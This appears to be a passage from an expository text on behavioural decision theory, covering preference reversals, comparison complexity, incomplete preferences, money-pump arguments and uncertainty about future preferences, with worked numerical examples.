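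Gijs van de Kuilen tested the hypothesis in *Subjective Probability Weighting and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (2009), an experiment with 62 participants. It measured probability weighting, the tendency to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. For example, someone might give a 10% chance the weight of 20% and a 90% chance the weight of 75%. Expected utility theory requires each weight to equal the probability, so a graph of one against the other should be a straight line. All the participants made repeated choices, but only some saw the result of each gamble immediately after choosing it. The weights of participants who saw the results moved significantly closer to the straight line, while those of the other participants did not.

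So practice was enough only with feedback, as Plott's hypothesis predicts. But feedback can also teach people a new way of judging gambles. To tell whether people are discovering preferences they already had or learning new ones, an experiment needs a case in which the two lead to different behaviour.

### Prices that shape preferences

Chris Starmer, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden found such a case in repeated auctions. They compared the discovered preference hypothesis with what they called shaping, in which people unsure how much something is worth to them take the market price as a cue.

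Suppose a woman bids $6 for a lottery ticket that is worth $6 to her, and the market price turns out to be $9. She doesn't buy the ticket, but she has lost nothing, because she would not have wanted it at $9. If the market only helps people act on preferences they already have, she has no reason to change her bid, but if prices shape preferences, she will bid more in the next round.

In *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (2003), Loomes, Starmer and Sugden studied the gap between what people will pay for a lottery and the higher amount they demand to give it up. The gap shrank as participants gained experience, which both accounts can explain. But bids also tended to move towards the previous round's price, which favours shaping. A price can be a good reason to change a bid if other traders know something about the product, but this is less plausible when everybody can see the lottery's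 prizes and probabilities.

Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Starmer reported a further problem for Plott in *Market Experience Eliminates Some Anomalies – and Creates New Ones* (2009). Preference reversals of the usual kind became less common with market experience, but other inconsistencies appeared. This is hard to explain if markets simply uncover a consistent ranking.

Because of shaping, traders in the previous section's market experiments may become consistent by adopting the price they all see rather than by discovering their own valuations.

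### Learning that stops too early

Even people who have stable preferences may never discover all of them. Jason Delaney, Sarah Jacobson and Thorsten Moenig studied this in *Preference Discovery* (2020) by having participants choose repeatedly among fictitious goods. The experimenters fixed each good's value, but participants started with only rough guesses and had to choose a good to learn its value.

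They learned most of the values, but not all. They reversed their choices mainly in the early rounds and tried fewer new goods as time went on. They were more likely to never learn a good's value if the good was rare, if their initial guess of its value was low, or if it often appeared next to goods that looked attractive.

This kind of learning also makes people too pessimistic. Suppose two untried goods are each worth 8, and a person guesses that one is worth 10 and the other 5. If she already has a good worth 7, she will try the one she overestimates and correct her guess. She has no apparent reason to try the one she underestimates, so she may go on believing it is worth 5. Her choices are now consistent, but she chooses a good worth 7 over one worth 8.

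Stopping early can be rational, as it was for the agent in Weitzman's search problem who left some boxes closed. But because people may stop early, consistent choices don't prove that a person has discovered what she likes. The experiment also cannot show that people have preferences of their own to discover, because the experimenters supplied the preferences.

### What makes a comparison hard

The idea that inconsistent answers are noisy measurements has a long history, but random noise alone can't explain why nearly all reversals go in the same direction. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, which they revised in October 2026, offer a model in which noise has a systematic effect on prices. The person has a fixed utility for each option but gets only an imperfect signal of which of two options is better. The signal is more reliable when the comparison is easier,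 and the ease of comparing x with y increases with the ratio

|U(x) − U(y)| / D(x, y)

where U is utility and D is a measure of how dissimilar the options are. For options with several features, D adds up all the differences between them, measured in utility, without letting advantages and disadvantages cancel out.

Suppose one option scores 10, 7 and 9 on three equally important features, and another scores 3, 15 and 5. The first is better by 7 and 4 but worse by 8. Its net advantage is 3 and the differences add up to 19, so the ratio of the two is 3/19, or about 0.16. If the first option instead scored 3, 14 and 9, it would still be better by 3 overall, but it would be worse by only 1 on one feature and better by 4 on another, so the ratio would rise to 3/5. When one option is at least as good as the other on every feature and better on some, there is nothing to trade off and the ratio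 reaches its maximum of 1.

For lotteries, the measure lines up the outcomes of each one from worst to best and compares them position by position. Take the pair that Shubatt and Yang use to illustrate preference reversals:

- Long shot: a 19% chance of $23.50
- Likely bet: a 94% chance of $4.75

Both bets have an average payoff of about $4.47. If we assume for simplicity that utility equals dollars, the long shot is better than a certain $3 by $20.50 in 19% of positions and worse by $3 in the other 81%. The likely bet is better than a certain $3 by $1.75 in 94% of positions and worse by $3 in the other 6%.

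| Compared with $3 for certain | Advantage | Disadvantage | Net advantage | D | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 3.90 | 2.43 | 1.47 | 6.33 | 0.23 |
| Likely bet | 1.65 | 0.18 | 1.47 | 1.83 | 0.80 |

Each bet is worth $1.47 more than the sure payment on average, but this is much easier to see for the likely bet.

Shubatt and Yang tested their measure on choices between phone plans. Participants chose for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, so one plan was always cheapest. They gave different answers to the same problem about 5% of the time when the ratio was close to 1, and more than four times as often when it was close to 0. The result held after controlling for how much money was at stake, so close prices alone did not explain it. For lotteries, inconsistency rose from 16% to nearly 30%.

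Enke and Shubatt (2023), in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, had developed a similar measure using a different method. They gave participants a fixed bonus for picking the lottery with the higher average payoff, across 2,220 problems, and then looked for the features that best predicted mistakes. They used these features to build an index of objective complexity, which is the predicted error rate for a problem. A second index, of subjective complexity, predicts how likely people think it is that they have made a mistake. Researchers can calculate both indices from the lotteries alone.

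The most important feature was excess dissimilarity, which is D minus the difference in average payoffs. In the comparison with $3, it is 6.33 − 1.47 = 4.86 for the long shot and 0.36 for the likely bet. Enke and Shubatt then applied the objective index to about a million ordinary choices between lotteries, across 11,000 problems. People contradicted themselves far more often in the most complex problems than in the simplest. The index depends on assuming that whatever makes average payoffs hard to compare also makes utilities hard to compare. This is plausible, and people report more doubt about their choices when the index is high. But nobody can observe errors directly when people are free to choose what they like.

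Noise of this kind can look like a preference. Suppose a person cares only about average payoffs, and when a sure payment is smaller than a simple lottery's average, she chooses the lottery 90% of the time. If a more complex lottery with the same average makes her less certain which option is better, she might choose it only 65% of the time, and an economist might conclude that she dislikes risk. If the sure payment were larger than the lottery's average, the same noise could lead her to choose the lottery 35% of the time instead of 10%, and she would seem to like risk.

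### Prices pulled towards the middle

In Shubatt and Yang's experiments, people state a price by going down a list of sure payments and choosing, in each row, between the payment and the lottery. The row where they switch shows how much they think the lottery is worth. They can easily rank the payments. But someone who has no idea how the lottery compares with them considers every position on the list equally likely for it, so her best estimate is the middle. The harder the comparison, the more her price shifts toward the middle.

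The long shot could be worth anything from $0 to $23.50, so the middle is $11.75. For the likely bet, the middle is about $2.38. Consider someone who dislikes risk a little and would, with perfect insight, value the long shot at $4.00 and the likely bet at $4.40. If both prices moved a fifth of the way towards the middle, they would be

Long shot: 4.00 + 0.2 × (11.75 − 4.00) = $5.55

Likely bet: 4.40 − 0.2 × (4.40 − 2.38) = $4.00

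She would price the long shot higher even though she prefers the likely bet. In the model, the gap should be even wider, because the long shot is harder to compare with money, so its price moves further. When she chooses directly between the bets, no list pulls her answer towards the middle. She may still make mistakes, but she will pick the bet she prefers more often than not.

The model also implies that a different list should change the result. If people state the value of each bet as a chance of winning $24, the long shot becomes the easier one to value, because a 19% chance of $23.50 is almost the same as a 19% chance of $24. Against a 15% chance of $24, for instance, the ratio is 0.85 for the long shot and 0.13 for the likely bet. The likely bet could be equivalent to any chance between 0% and 94%, so its valuation should move up towards the midpoint, 47%.

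Shubatt and Yang tried this with 151 participants, using three long shots and three likely bets, each with smaller and larger prizes. Participants chose between pairs of bets, and also valued every bet either in money or as a chance of winning a fixed prize. Most choices favoured the likely bets, but average valuations in money favoured the long shots, which is the usual reversal. Average valuations in probabilities favoured the likely bets, as the choices did, so the reversal vanished at the group level. The medians showed much the same pattern.

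Participants' own uncertainty changed in the same way. They were 56% more uncertain about their valuations of long shots than of likely bets when valuing them in money, but 16% less uncertain when using probabilities. A parallel experiment with 152 people produced similar results for delayed payments, such as $27 in 750 days against $8.25 in 30 days. The reversal appeared when people valued the payments in money today, but not when they named the delay that would make a fixed sum equally good.

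### One preference or only a good fit

The model implies that valuing the bets in probabilities also distorts people's true ranking, because it overstates the value of the likely bet. Most people choose that bet, so these valuations may agree with their choices because of this error rather than because both methods are accurate.

Scale compatibility can also explain the result without assuming a stable preference. It predicts that people will favour big prizes when they answer in money and high chances of winning when they answer in probabilities.

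Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, report a more demanding test. They asked 252 people to value pairs of lotteries in four ways that should all produce the same order. Each pair had a riskier and a safer lottery with the same average payoff. In one pair, the riskier lottery was a 2% chance of $30 and the safer one was a 20% chance of $3. In another, they were an 18% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $27. The majority ranked the lotteries differently under each method:

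| How people stated the value | Higher in pairs like 2% of $30 and 20% of $3 | Higher in pairs like 18% of $30 and 20% of $27 |
|---|---|---|
| As a sum won with a 20% chance | Riskier | Safer |
| As a sum won with a 50% chance | Riskier | Riskier |
| As a chance of winning $30 | Safer | Riskier |
| As a chance of winning $40 | Safer | Safer |

Individual participants also contradicted themselves. For the first pair, 73% ranked the lotteries one way when they answered by giving a sum to be won with a 50% chance, and the opposite way when they answered by giving a chance of winning $40. If each answer were at least as likely to be right as wrong, and errors on the two answers were independent, at most half of the participants should have reversed their ranking.

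Scale compatibility cannot easily explain the top row, where people answering in money favour the lottery with a $27 prize over the one with a $30 prize, but the noise model can. It is trivial to compare a 20% chance of $27 with other sums won with a 20% chance, but not an 18% chance of $30, so only the riskier lottery's valuation is pulled towards the middle, which in this pair means downwards.

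This is good evidence that the difficulty of comparisons biases people's valuations, but much weaker evidence that a stable preference lies underneath. Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that anyone explaining their results must give up either consistent preferences or the assumption that errors are unbiased, and they choose to keep consistent preferences. Somebody who thinks that people construct their preferences could accept everything the model implies about difficult comparisons and treat it as a description of how people construct them.

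The model also treats direct choices as unbiased, which is doubtful. Because of the prominence effect, people may give too much weight to the most important feature when they choose, so the majority's choice between two options is not a reliable guide to an underlying ranking either.

The strongest support for the noise account comes from the phone plans, where there was a correct answer and the same measure of difficulty predicted who would miss it. People with a definite goal can therefore be as inconsistent as people choosing between gambles, so reversals are compatible with a stable ranking but don't confirm one.

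The model is still useful to researchers who accept that assumption, because it implies that the level of a single valuation is unreliable but the difference between two valuations can be informative if both comparisons are equally hard. By this standard, pricing a lottery in money is a poor way to measure someone's dislike of risk, but some recent experiments that compare carefully matched pairs of valuations are sound.

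### Risk-like patterns without risk

If people misjudge phone plans because adding up costs is difficult, they may misjudge lotteries for the same reason. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this by removing the risk from lotteries but keeping the arithmetic. Participants saw a description of 100 boxes, of which, for example, 90 contained $25 each and 10 contained nothing. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random and paid out its contents, so a participant had a 90% chance of $25. In the other version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the computer paid out the total in all the boxes divided by 100. The mirror was therefore worth exactly $22.50, and any other valuation was a mistake.

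Participants valued 12 lotteries and their mirrors. Their valuations of the lotteries showed the familiar fourfold pattern. People value a small chance of a gain at more than its average payoff and a large chance at less, and they do the opposite with losses. Many psychologists and economists explain this pattern by probability weighting, a central part of prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 as an account of risky choice.

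The same pattern appeared in the mirrors, which involve no probabilities. *Simplicity Equivalents* (Oprea 2022), an early draft of the work, reported that the pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. People who showed it strongly in one task also tended to do so in the other. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a systematic mistake caused by the difficulty of valuing lotteries, and that governments should not treat it as something people want.

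Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalyzed the data and reached a different conclusion. Simonsohn writes on the blog Data Colada that 75% of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions, which each had only three possible answers. Among the other 25%, the median valuation was correct for the mirrors but still followed prospect theory for the lotteries. About 21% of all participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more highly than a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments by other researchers.

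Confusion can produce the fourfold pattern by itself. Someone who answers at random on a list from $0 to $25 will give about $12.50 on average, which is too much for a 10% chance of $25 and too little for a 90% chance. She will make the same errors with lotteries and mirrors, so careless participants could also explain the link between the two tasks. In a follow-up by Wu, people chose between two options instead of naming a price, so random answers could not create the pattern. Participants took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors.

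In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the questions were meant to train participants rather than test them, and that error rates fell sharply as participants worked through them. Excluding anyone who made an error therefore removes many people who understood the task by the time it began. Oprea also objects to the use of medians. Even among participants who made no errors, the average valuation of the mirrors deviated significantly from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the link between lotteries and mirrors remained about as strong.

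The two sides' figures are compatible. If slightly more than half of the careful participants value a mirror correctly and most of the rest err in the same direction, the median will be correct but the average will not. Oprea's evidence shows that some people produce risk-like patterns where there is no risk. But most of the careful participants valued mirrors correctly and still valued lotteries at something other than their average payoff, so difficulty with the arithmetic probably doesn't fully explain their lottery valuations.

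In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Peter Wakker (2025) accepts that riskless tasks can produce these patterns but objects to the conclusion Oprea draws from them. He argues that a preference about risk can share features with riskless judgements and still be a preference about risk. Kahneman and Tversky based prospect theory partly on general principles of perception, such as the way people notice changes in brightness or temperature, and they described its departures from expected utility theory as normatively unacceptable.

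Part of the dispute is about what "preference" means. Oprea uses it for the ranking that should count in judging a person's welfare, whereas economists usually mean whatever ranking her choices reveal. Wakker argues that Oprea's claim is true but not new in the first sense, and does not follow from the evidence in the second. The criticism is logically fair, but a defender of stable preferences needs the first sense, because a person's inconsistent answers are mistakes only if they depart from a ranking she would stand by.

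### Telling a preference from an error

If some choices are mistakes, economists need a way to recognize them that does not depend on their own opinion of what people should want. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compare three methods in experiments with more than 4,000 participants and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information, knew exactly what the person cared about and made no errors in pursuing it would have chosen differently. An improvable choice is not always a mistake, because a shortcut may save enough effort to be worth using even if it sometimes leads to a worse option.

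The experiments focused on two patterns in risky choice. One is a reluctance to take even small gambles with favourable odds. The other is the common ratio effect, which is related to Allais's problem. Someone might prefer $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $45, but prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The chances in the second choice are a quarter of those in the first, so expected utility theory requires the same preference in both.

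The three methods disagree about whether these patterns are signs of error:

| Method | What counts as evidence that a choice is improvable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Characterization assessment | The person misunderstands the options | Does not attribute either pattern to error |
| Decision confidence | The person has little confidence in her choice | Attributes the absence of the patterns to error |
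| Pattern matching | The same pattern occurs in a similar task with a correct answer | Attributes the patterns to error |

Characterization assessment is the narrowest method, since it can detect only the misunderstandings that a researcher thinks to ask about. Bernheim and colleagues tested it on riskless tasks, where they knew the correct answers. When it flagged a choice as improvable, it was usually right, but it missed a substantial share of the improvable choices. The two patterns pass this test, but given these misses, that is only weak evidence that they are genuine preferences.

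The other methods flag more choices as errors, but they can flag sound choices too. This is a more serious fault than missing an error, because economists use these tests to decide which choices to ignore when they infer what someone wants. They can add tests to catch missed errors, but those tests won't restore a sound choice they have already excluded.

People often reported low confidence for reasons unrelated to choosing badly. Some were unsure whether the gamble they had picked would pay off, even if they were certain it was the right choice. Others found the options almost equally good, or were not sure what they ought to care about. This is consistent with Shubatt and Yang's finding that people feel less certain about harder valuations, but it makes such uncertainty poor evidence of error.

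Pattern matching, the method Oprea used, works only if the two tasks produce the same pattern for the same reason. Bernheim and colleagues found that some participants thought the riskless tasks involved risk. When the researchers made the absence of risk more obvious, or considered only tasks that participants had understood, both patterns became much weaker in the riskless tasks but remained strong in the risky ones. Further analysis suggested that the remaining similarity did not indicate errors in the risky choices either. These results support the objection by Banki and colleagues, with far more participants.

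The results provide no reliable general test of whether stable preferences lie behind inconsistent answers. Economists can sometimes show that a person misunderstood her options, and they can identify errors when they have set the goal themselves, as with the phone plans. They have much more difficulty when someone understands two gambles but ranks them one way when choosing and the other way when setting prices.

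Bernheim and colleagues also doubt that evidence could ever show that a person who understood her options perfectly, and chose the best one by her own criteria, should have used different criteria. They define an improvable choice in terms of what the person cares about, so the definition applies only if her concerns are already definite enough to rank the options. If she has no ranking of two gambles until somebody asks for one, even a planner who knew everything about her could not say which of her two inconsistent answers was the error.

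## Missing preferences and preferences that change

A person can understand two options perfectly, think about them for as long as she likes and still not prefer either. She can also have a clear preference today and expect to have a different one in ten years. Better ways of asking would not solve either problem, because she is not misreporting a ranking.

### The small-improvement test

A graduate can become an architect or a teacher. She has thought hard about both offers and prefers neither to the other. If her preferences are complete, she must be indifferent between them.

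Improving one of two options slightly can test whether someone is indifferent between them. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) gives the example of two pots that each contain ten one-dollar bills. Someone who is indifferent between the pots will prefer whichever one gets an eleventh bill. Suppose the architecture firm adds $500 to its salary. The graduate prefers this to the firm's first offer, but she may still not prefer it to teaching. If so, she was not indifferent before. She has a preferential gap, meaning she does not weakly prefer either job to the other, which violates completeness.

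The test relies on transitivity. If she were indifferent between the two original jobs and preferred the better-paid architect's job to the original one, transitivity would require her to prefer it to teaching as well. A defender of completeness could give up transitivity instead. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so may be indifferent within each pair, but who prefers three lumps to one. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) identifies exactly which rationality conditions such tests need to reveal incompleteness. But whether the graduate's preferences are incomplete or intransitive, no single utility function can represent them.

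### Doubts about completeness

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He thought several axioms described real life inaccurately, but found this one hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. One of his examples, which Gustafsson retells, is a person who prefers cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is very likely, but prefers the lottery if coffee is unlikely. There need not be an exact probability at which she is indifferent. Over a range of probabilities, she may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them.

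Missing preferences affect how we measure utility. If the conservationist had a gap in her preferences at every chance of eradication between 0.1 and 0.3, instead of a single point of indifference at 0.2, a thriving cactus would have a range of utilities from 10 to 30 for her.

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that completeness is commonly defended on the grounds that people make choices in the end. The graduate will take one of the jobs, but she may pick it arbitrarily, which does not show that she is indifferent. Savage instead worked with the relation "is not preferred to". This relation is always complete, because nobody strictly prefers each of two options to the other. But it then violates transitivity. The better-paid architect's job is not preferred to teaching, and teaching is not preferred to the original architect's job, yet the better-paid job is preferred to the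 original one.

Gustafsson makes completeness less demanding by treating a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one compared them. A calculator stores a method for adding numbers, not the sum of every pair. Likewise, a person does not need an opinion on every pair of lotteries if she has a method that would produce one. This answers the objection that nobody has time to rank everything, but not the objection raised by the graduate, who has compared the jobs and still has no ranking.

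Gaps in preferences may also explain some of the inconsistent answers in earlier sections. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) treats the systematic effects of how options are presented as a stronger argument against completeness than random fluctuations. Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok argued in 2006 that preference reversals are consistent with rational choice under incomplete preferences. If a person's preferences have a gap between two bets, she can choose one and put a higher price on the other without contradicting any preference she has.

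### A set of utility functions

Someone with gaps can still have orderly preferences. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that if preferences between lotteries satisfy the other standard axioms, a set of utility functions can represent them. As Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, write the model, an agent weakly prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when

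Σ p(z)·u(z) ≥ Σ q(z)·u(z) for every u in U

where z ranges over the outcomes and U is her set of utility functions. If two functions in the set disagree about which lottery is better, she has a gap. If the set contains only one function, the model reduces to expected utility theory. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) describes such an agent as behaving as if she were uncertain which utility function to rely on.

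Suppose the graduate has two utility functions. Income matters more in u₁, and free time matters more in u₂. She can also become a civil servant.

| | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Architect | 70 | 40 |
| Architect with $500 more | 71 | 41 |
| Teacher | 50 | 60 |
| Civil servant | 55 | 45 |

The raise improves the architect's job under both functions, so she prefers the better-paid version to the original. But u₁ still favours architecture and u₂ still favours teaching, so the raise does not settle the choice. If "maximize" means choosing a job that is at least as good as all the others under both functions, she cannot do it, because there is no such job. If it means not choosing a job when she prefers another, she rules out only the architect's job at its original pay and has three jobs left.

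The philosopher Caspar Hare proposed a stricter rule, prospectism, in 2010. It permits an option only if the option is best under at least one complete ranking that fits the agent's preferences. We can represent these rankings by weighted averages of the two functions. If w is the weight on u₁, the jobs score 41 + 30w (better-paid architect), 60 − 10w (teacher) and 45 + 10w (civil servant). The civil servant's job beats teaching only if w is above 0.75 and beats architecture only if w is below 0.2, so prospectism rules it out and permits the other two. Kaivanto's *Ensemble Prospectism* (2016) refines Hare's rule to protect it from a weak kind of money pump.

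The civil servant's job also raises a problem for the model. If the graduate tosses a coin between the original architect's job and teaching, her expected utility is 60 under u₁ and 50 under u₂. Both are higher than for the civil servant's job, so she prefers the toss. But she does not prefer either the architect's job or teaching to the civil servant's job. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, gives a similar example with apples and oranges. He argues that a person should not prefer a lottery to what she has if she prefers none of its outcomes to what she has, because she will get one of those outcomes and never their average. This principle is uncontroversial when preferences are complete. Lederman proves that it conflicts with independence if preferences are incomplete over a sufficiently rich set of outcomes, and he develops a consistent theory that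 keeps the principle and weakens independence. Dropping completeness may therefore mean revising other axioms too.

An agent's preferences can also have gaps because of her beliefs. If she can only narrow the probability of an event to a range, one act may be better than another at one end of the range and worse at the other. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015) write in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* that even von Neumann and Morgenstern recognised it was unrealistic to expect an agent always to be able to compare alternatives. Later theories use sets of expected utilities, which can reflect uncertainty about probabilities, utilities or both.

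### Options that are too complex to compare

The graduate has a gap because her values conflict. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2020) shows how gaps can arise even if an agent has a single utility function and a single set of probabilities. In its model, called Simple Bounds, the agent understands an act if there is a sure outcome that she considers equally good. The model also makes assumptions about which acts she understands, for example that if she understands an act, she also understands some act that divides the states less finely. It follows that there is a number N such that she understands an act exactly when it takes at most N different values, ignoring events with zero probability. She compares these simple acts by their expected utility.

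She can still recognise when one act is at least as good as another in every state, so she can place a complex act between two simple ones. Suppose N is 2 for the conservationist. Releasing the moth has three possible values for her: 100 with probability 0.5, 0 with probability 0.3, and −150 with probability 0.2. The best two-valued act that is never better than release gives 100 if the moth eats the cactus and −150 otherwise. The worst two-valued act that is never worse than release gives 100 if the moth eats the cactus and 0 otherwise.

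Lower bound: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−150) = −25

Upper bound: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

The chemical treatment is worth 30 in every state, which falls between her bounds for release, so she cannot rank the two. Her full expected utility for release is 20, so an agent with a larger N would choose the chemical. Valenzuela-Stookey also considers how an agent might choose between options she cannot rank. A cautious agent values a complex act at its lower bound and would use the chemical, while a reckless one values it at its upper bound and would release the moth. In this model, cautious investors put more of their savings into safe assets, and cautious insurance buyers are overly sensitive to deductibles.

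If release were better by 5 in every state, the bounds would become −20 and 55, and the gap would remain. The small-improvement test therefore cannot show whether a gap comes from conflicting values or from complexity. The difference matters to defenders of expected utility theory because they can still use the theory as a standard for judging the choice of the conservationist, who would choose the chemical if she could do the calculation. Being better at calculation would not necessarily help the graduate.

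### The money pump against gaps

The main argument that gaps are irrational is a money pump. In the simplest version, the graduate has the architect's job and can swap it for the teaching job, then swap back to the architect's job at $100 less. Since she has a gap at each swap, she may accept both and end up in her original job at $100 less. But she may also refuse one of them, so she isn't forced to lose money.

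Gustafsson constructs a version meant to force the loss. The graduate holds the architect's job and knows she will receive up to four offers for it, in this order. Accepting one ends the trading, and if she refuses all four, she keeps the job at full pay.

| Offer | What she gets for the architect's job |
|---|---|
| 1 | The architect's job at $100 less |
| 2 | The architect's job at $200 less |
| 3 | The teaching job |
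| 4 | The teaching job at $100 less |

The argument needs the following premises:

- Small losses: if she has a gap between two jobs, she could attach a small loss to either one without closing it.
- Foresight: she predicts her later choices and takes them into account, at least at points she can reach without choosing irrationally.
- Separability: whether a choice is rational depends only on what she can still get, and not on what she could have had earlier.
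- Precaution: she should not pass up an option if this might leave her with something worse and could not lead to anything she prefers.
- No needless payment: it is irrational to pay knowingly for something she could have kept for free.
- No luck: if her preferences would force her to be irrational in some possible situation, they are irrational even if that situation never arises. The four offers must also be a possible situation.

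We can now work backwards from offer 4, where she has a gap between the architect's job and the teaching job at $100 less, so she might take either. Refusing the teaching job at offer 3 might therefore leave her with a worse-paid version of it, and could not lead to anything she prefers. Precaution requires her to accept. At offer 2, she is therefore choosing between the architect's job at $200 less and the teaching job, and might take either. Refusing offer 1 might therefore cost her $200 instead of $100, and again could not lead to anything she prefers. So she accepts offer 1 and pays $100 for a job she already had.

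The precaution premise is the most surprising, because she could refuse all four offers without acting against any preference. Gustafsson derives it from the simpler pump. Accepting both swaps there is irrational, so at least one of the two choices must be irrational. Separability rules out the second, because she has a gap between the remaining options. The first must therefore be irrational, even if she refuses the second swap, because its rationality cannot depend on what she actually does later. Taking this precaution protects her from the simpler pump, but it also makes her vulnerable to the longer one.

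### Refusing what is worse than an earlier option

Thornley replies that an agent with gaps in her preferences can follow a simple policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once the graduate has refused the architect's job at $100 less, she will not accept it at $200 less, nor will she accept a worse-paid version of the teaching job after refusing the original. If she refuses the first offer, she can now end up only with one of the two jobs at full pay, so she has no reason to pay $100.

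Thornley argues that the policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows all the trades in advance and she can predict her later choices. Suppose she has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. She prefers Y to Z, but the policy rules out Y because it is worse than X. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Both options are therefore worse than X, and she would have foreseen this and kept X.

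Gustafsson answered that the graduate's earlier options give her no reason to refuse anything now. Two teachers with the same preferences might each be able to switch to the architect's job at $100 less. One turned down that job at full pay last week, and the other never had the chance. The policy forbids only the first to switch, although both have the same options and the same future. If separability is right, the earlier offer should be ignored, like a sunk cost.

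The objection is strong against a policy that overrides preferences, but this policy applies only when the agent's preferences don't settle the choice. She then needs some other way to choose, and using her history seems no worse than tossing a coin. If she may use her history even in this limited way, separability is false and the money pump fails. A defender of completeness can still point out that once she has turned down the architect's job, she acts exactly as if she preferred teaching to the worse-paid version of that job.

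The policy is less convincing when an agent does not know which options she will have later. Suppose the graduate gives up the architect's job for the teaching job, and then the school unexpectedly closes, leaving her with only the architect's job at $100 less or unemployment. Both are worse than the job she gave up, so the policy forbids both, yet she obviously should take the architect's job. Thornley limits the defence to agents who know the trades in advance, and a real agent would need a more flexible rule.

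Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other axioms, transitivity, independence and continuity, assume completeness, so they also depend on the case for it. Thornley wrote the reply for a debate about artificial intelligence, in which some researchers had claimed that theorems show advanced AI systems must maximize expected utility or choose strategies that are worse by their own standards. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists, because the actual theorems assume completeness and the money-pump arguments for completeness depend on premises that may be false.

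### Guessing future preferences

Even an agent whose preferences are complete today may not know what she will want when the results of her choice arrive. March (1978), in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, points out that rational choice involves two guesses, one about uncertain future consequences and one about uncertain future preferences. Research on bounded rationality, including Simon's work on satisficing, had concentrated on the guess about consequences. March examines how the guess about preferences might change standard assumptions about tastes.

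A graduate who trains as an architect may correctly predict her salary, hours and projects but fail to predict that she will care more about free time by the time she qualifies. The standard formula has only one utility function, so using it means assuming that she can't be wrong about her future preferences.

David Kreps published a model of this problem in 1979. The agent first chooses a menu, which is a set of options, and later chooses one option from it. Kreps showed that if her ranking of menus is complete and transitive and meets two further conditions, she acts as if she valued a menu M at

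V(M) = Σ p(s) · max u(a, s)

Each s is a possible future state of her tastes, p(s) is its probability, and u(a, s) is the utility of option a in that state. She values a menu by finding the utility of its best option in each state and averaging these utilities, weighted by p(s). The first condition is that adding options never makes a menu worse. The second is that if adding some options to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger menu that contains it brings none either.

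Suppose a student can take a degree that leads only to architecture, one that leads only to teaching, or a general degree that leaves both open. She thinks there is a 60% chance she will end up caring most about design and a 40% chance she will care most about free time.

| | Cares most about design (0.6) | Cares most about free time (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Architect | 100 | 20 |
| Teacher | 40 | 80 |

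Architecture degree: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68

Teaching degree: 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 80 = 56

General degree: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92

The general degree is worth 24 more than the architecture degree because it lets her choose a career after she finds out what she wants. If she had to choose now, or were certain of her future tastes, having both careers open would be worth no more than having only the better one.

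This extends expected utility theory to agents who don't know their future preferences. But the agent must still know every option on each menu, and her ranking of menus must be complete. She doesn't need to have a list of possible future tastes in mind, because a theorist can construct one from her ranking. However, the ranking doesn't determine the probabilities separately from the utilities. Doubling p(s) and halving every utility in state s leaves the value of each menu unchanged, apart from a common rescaling to make the probabilities add up to 1. The first condition also rules out temptation. Someone trying to give up sugar may prefer a menu without dessert because she doesn't trust herself to refuse it.

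### Transformative experience

The student in Kreps's model can at least attach a number to being an architect with each set of tastes. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't do this for some of the most important choices in their lives. Paul's main example is having a first child. The argument has the following steps:

- To choose rationally in the usual way, a person must assign a value to what her life would be like with a child and without one.
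- She cannot know what having a child would be like for her until she has one.
- She therefore cannot assign that outcome a value before she chooses.

Having a child may also change what a woman cares about. She may value her independence most now but later care most about her child. Even if she could predict this change, she would still have to decide whether her present or future preferences should count.

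Richard Pettigrew replied in 2015 that uncertainty about utility can be treated like any other uncertainty. The woman does not know how much she would value being a parent, but she can give probabilities to different answers, using evidence such as the reports of people like her. Suppose a life without children has a utility of 50 for her. She thinks there is a 70% chance that parenthood would have a utility of 80 and a 30% chance that it would have a utility of 10. Having a child then scores

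0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 59

so she should have one. She doesn't need to know what parenthood is like, any more than a patient needs to know what a drug tastes like to estimate whether it will help.

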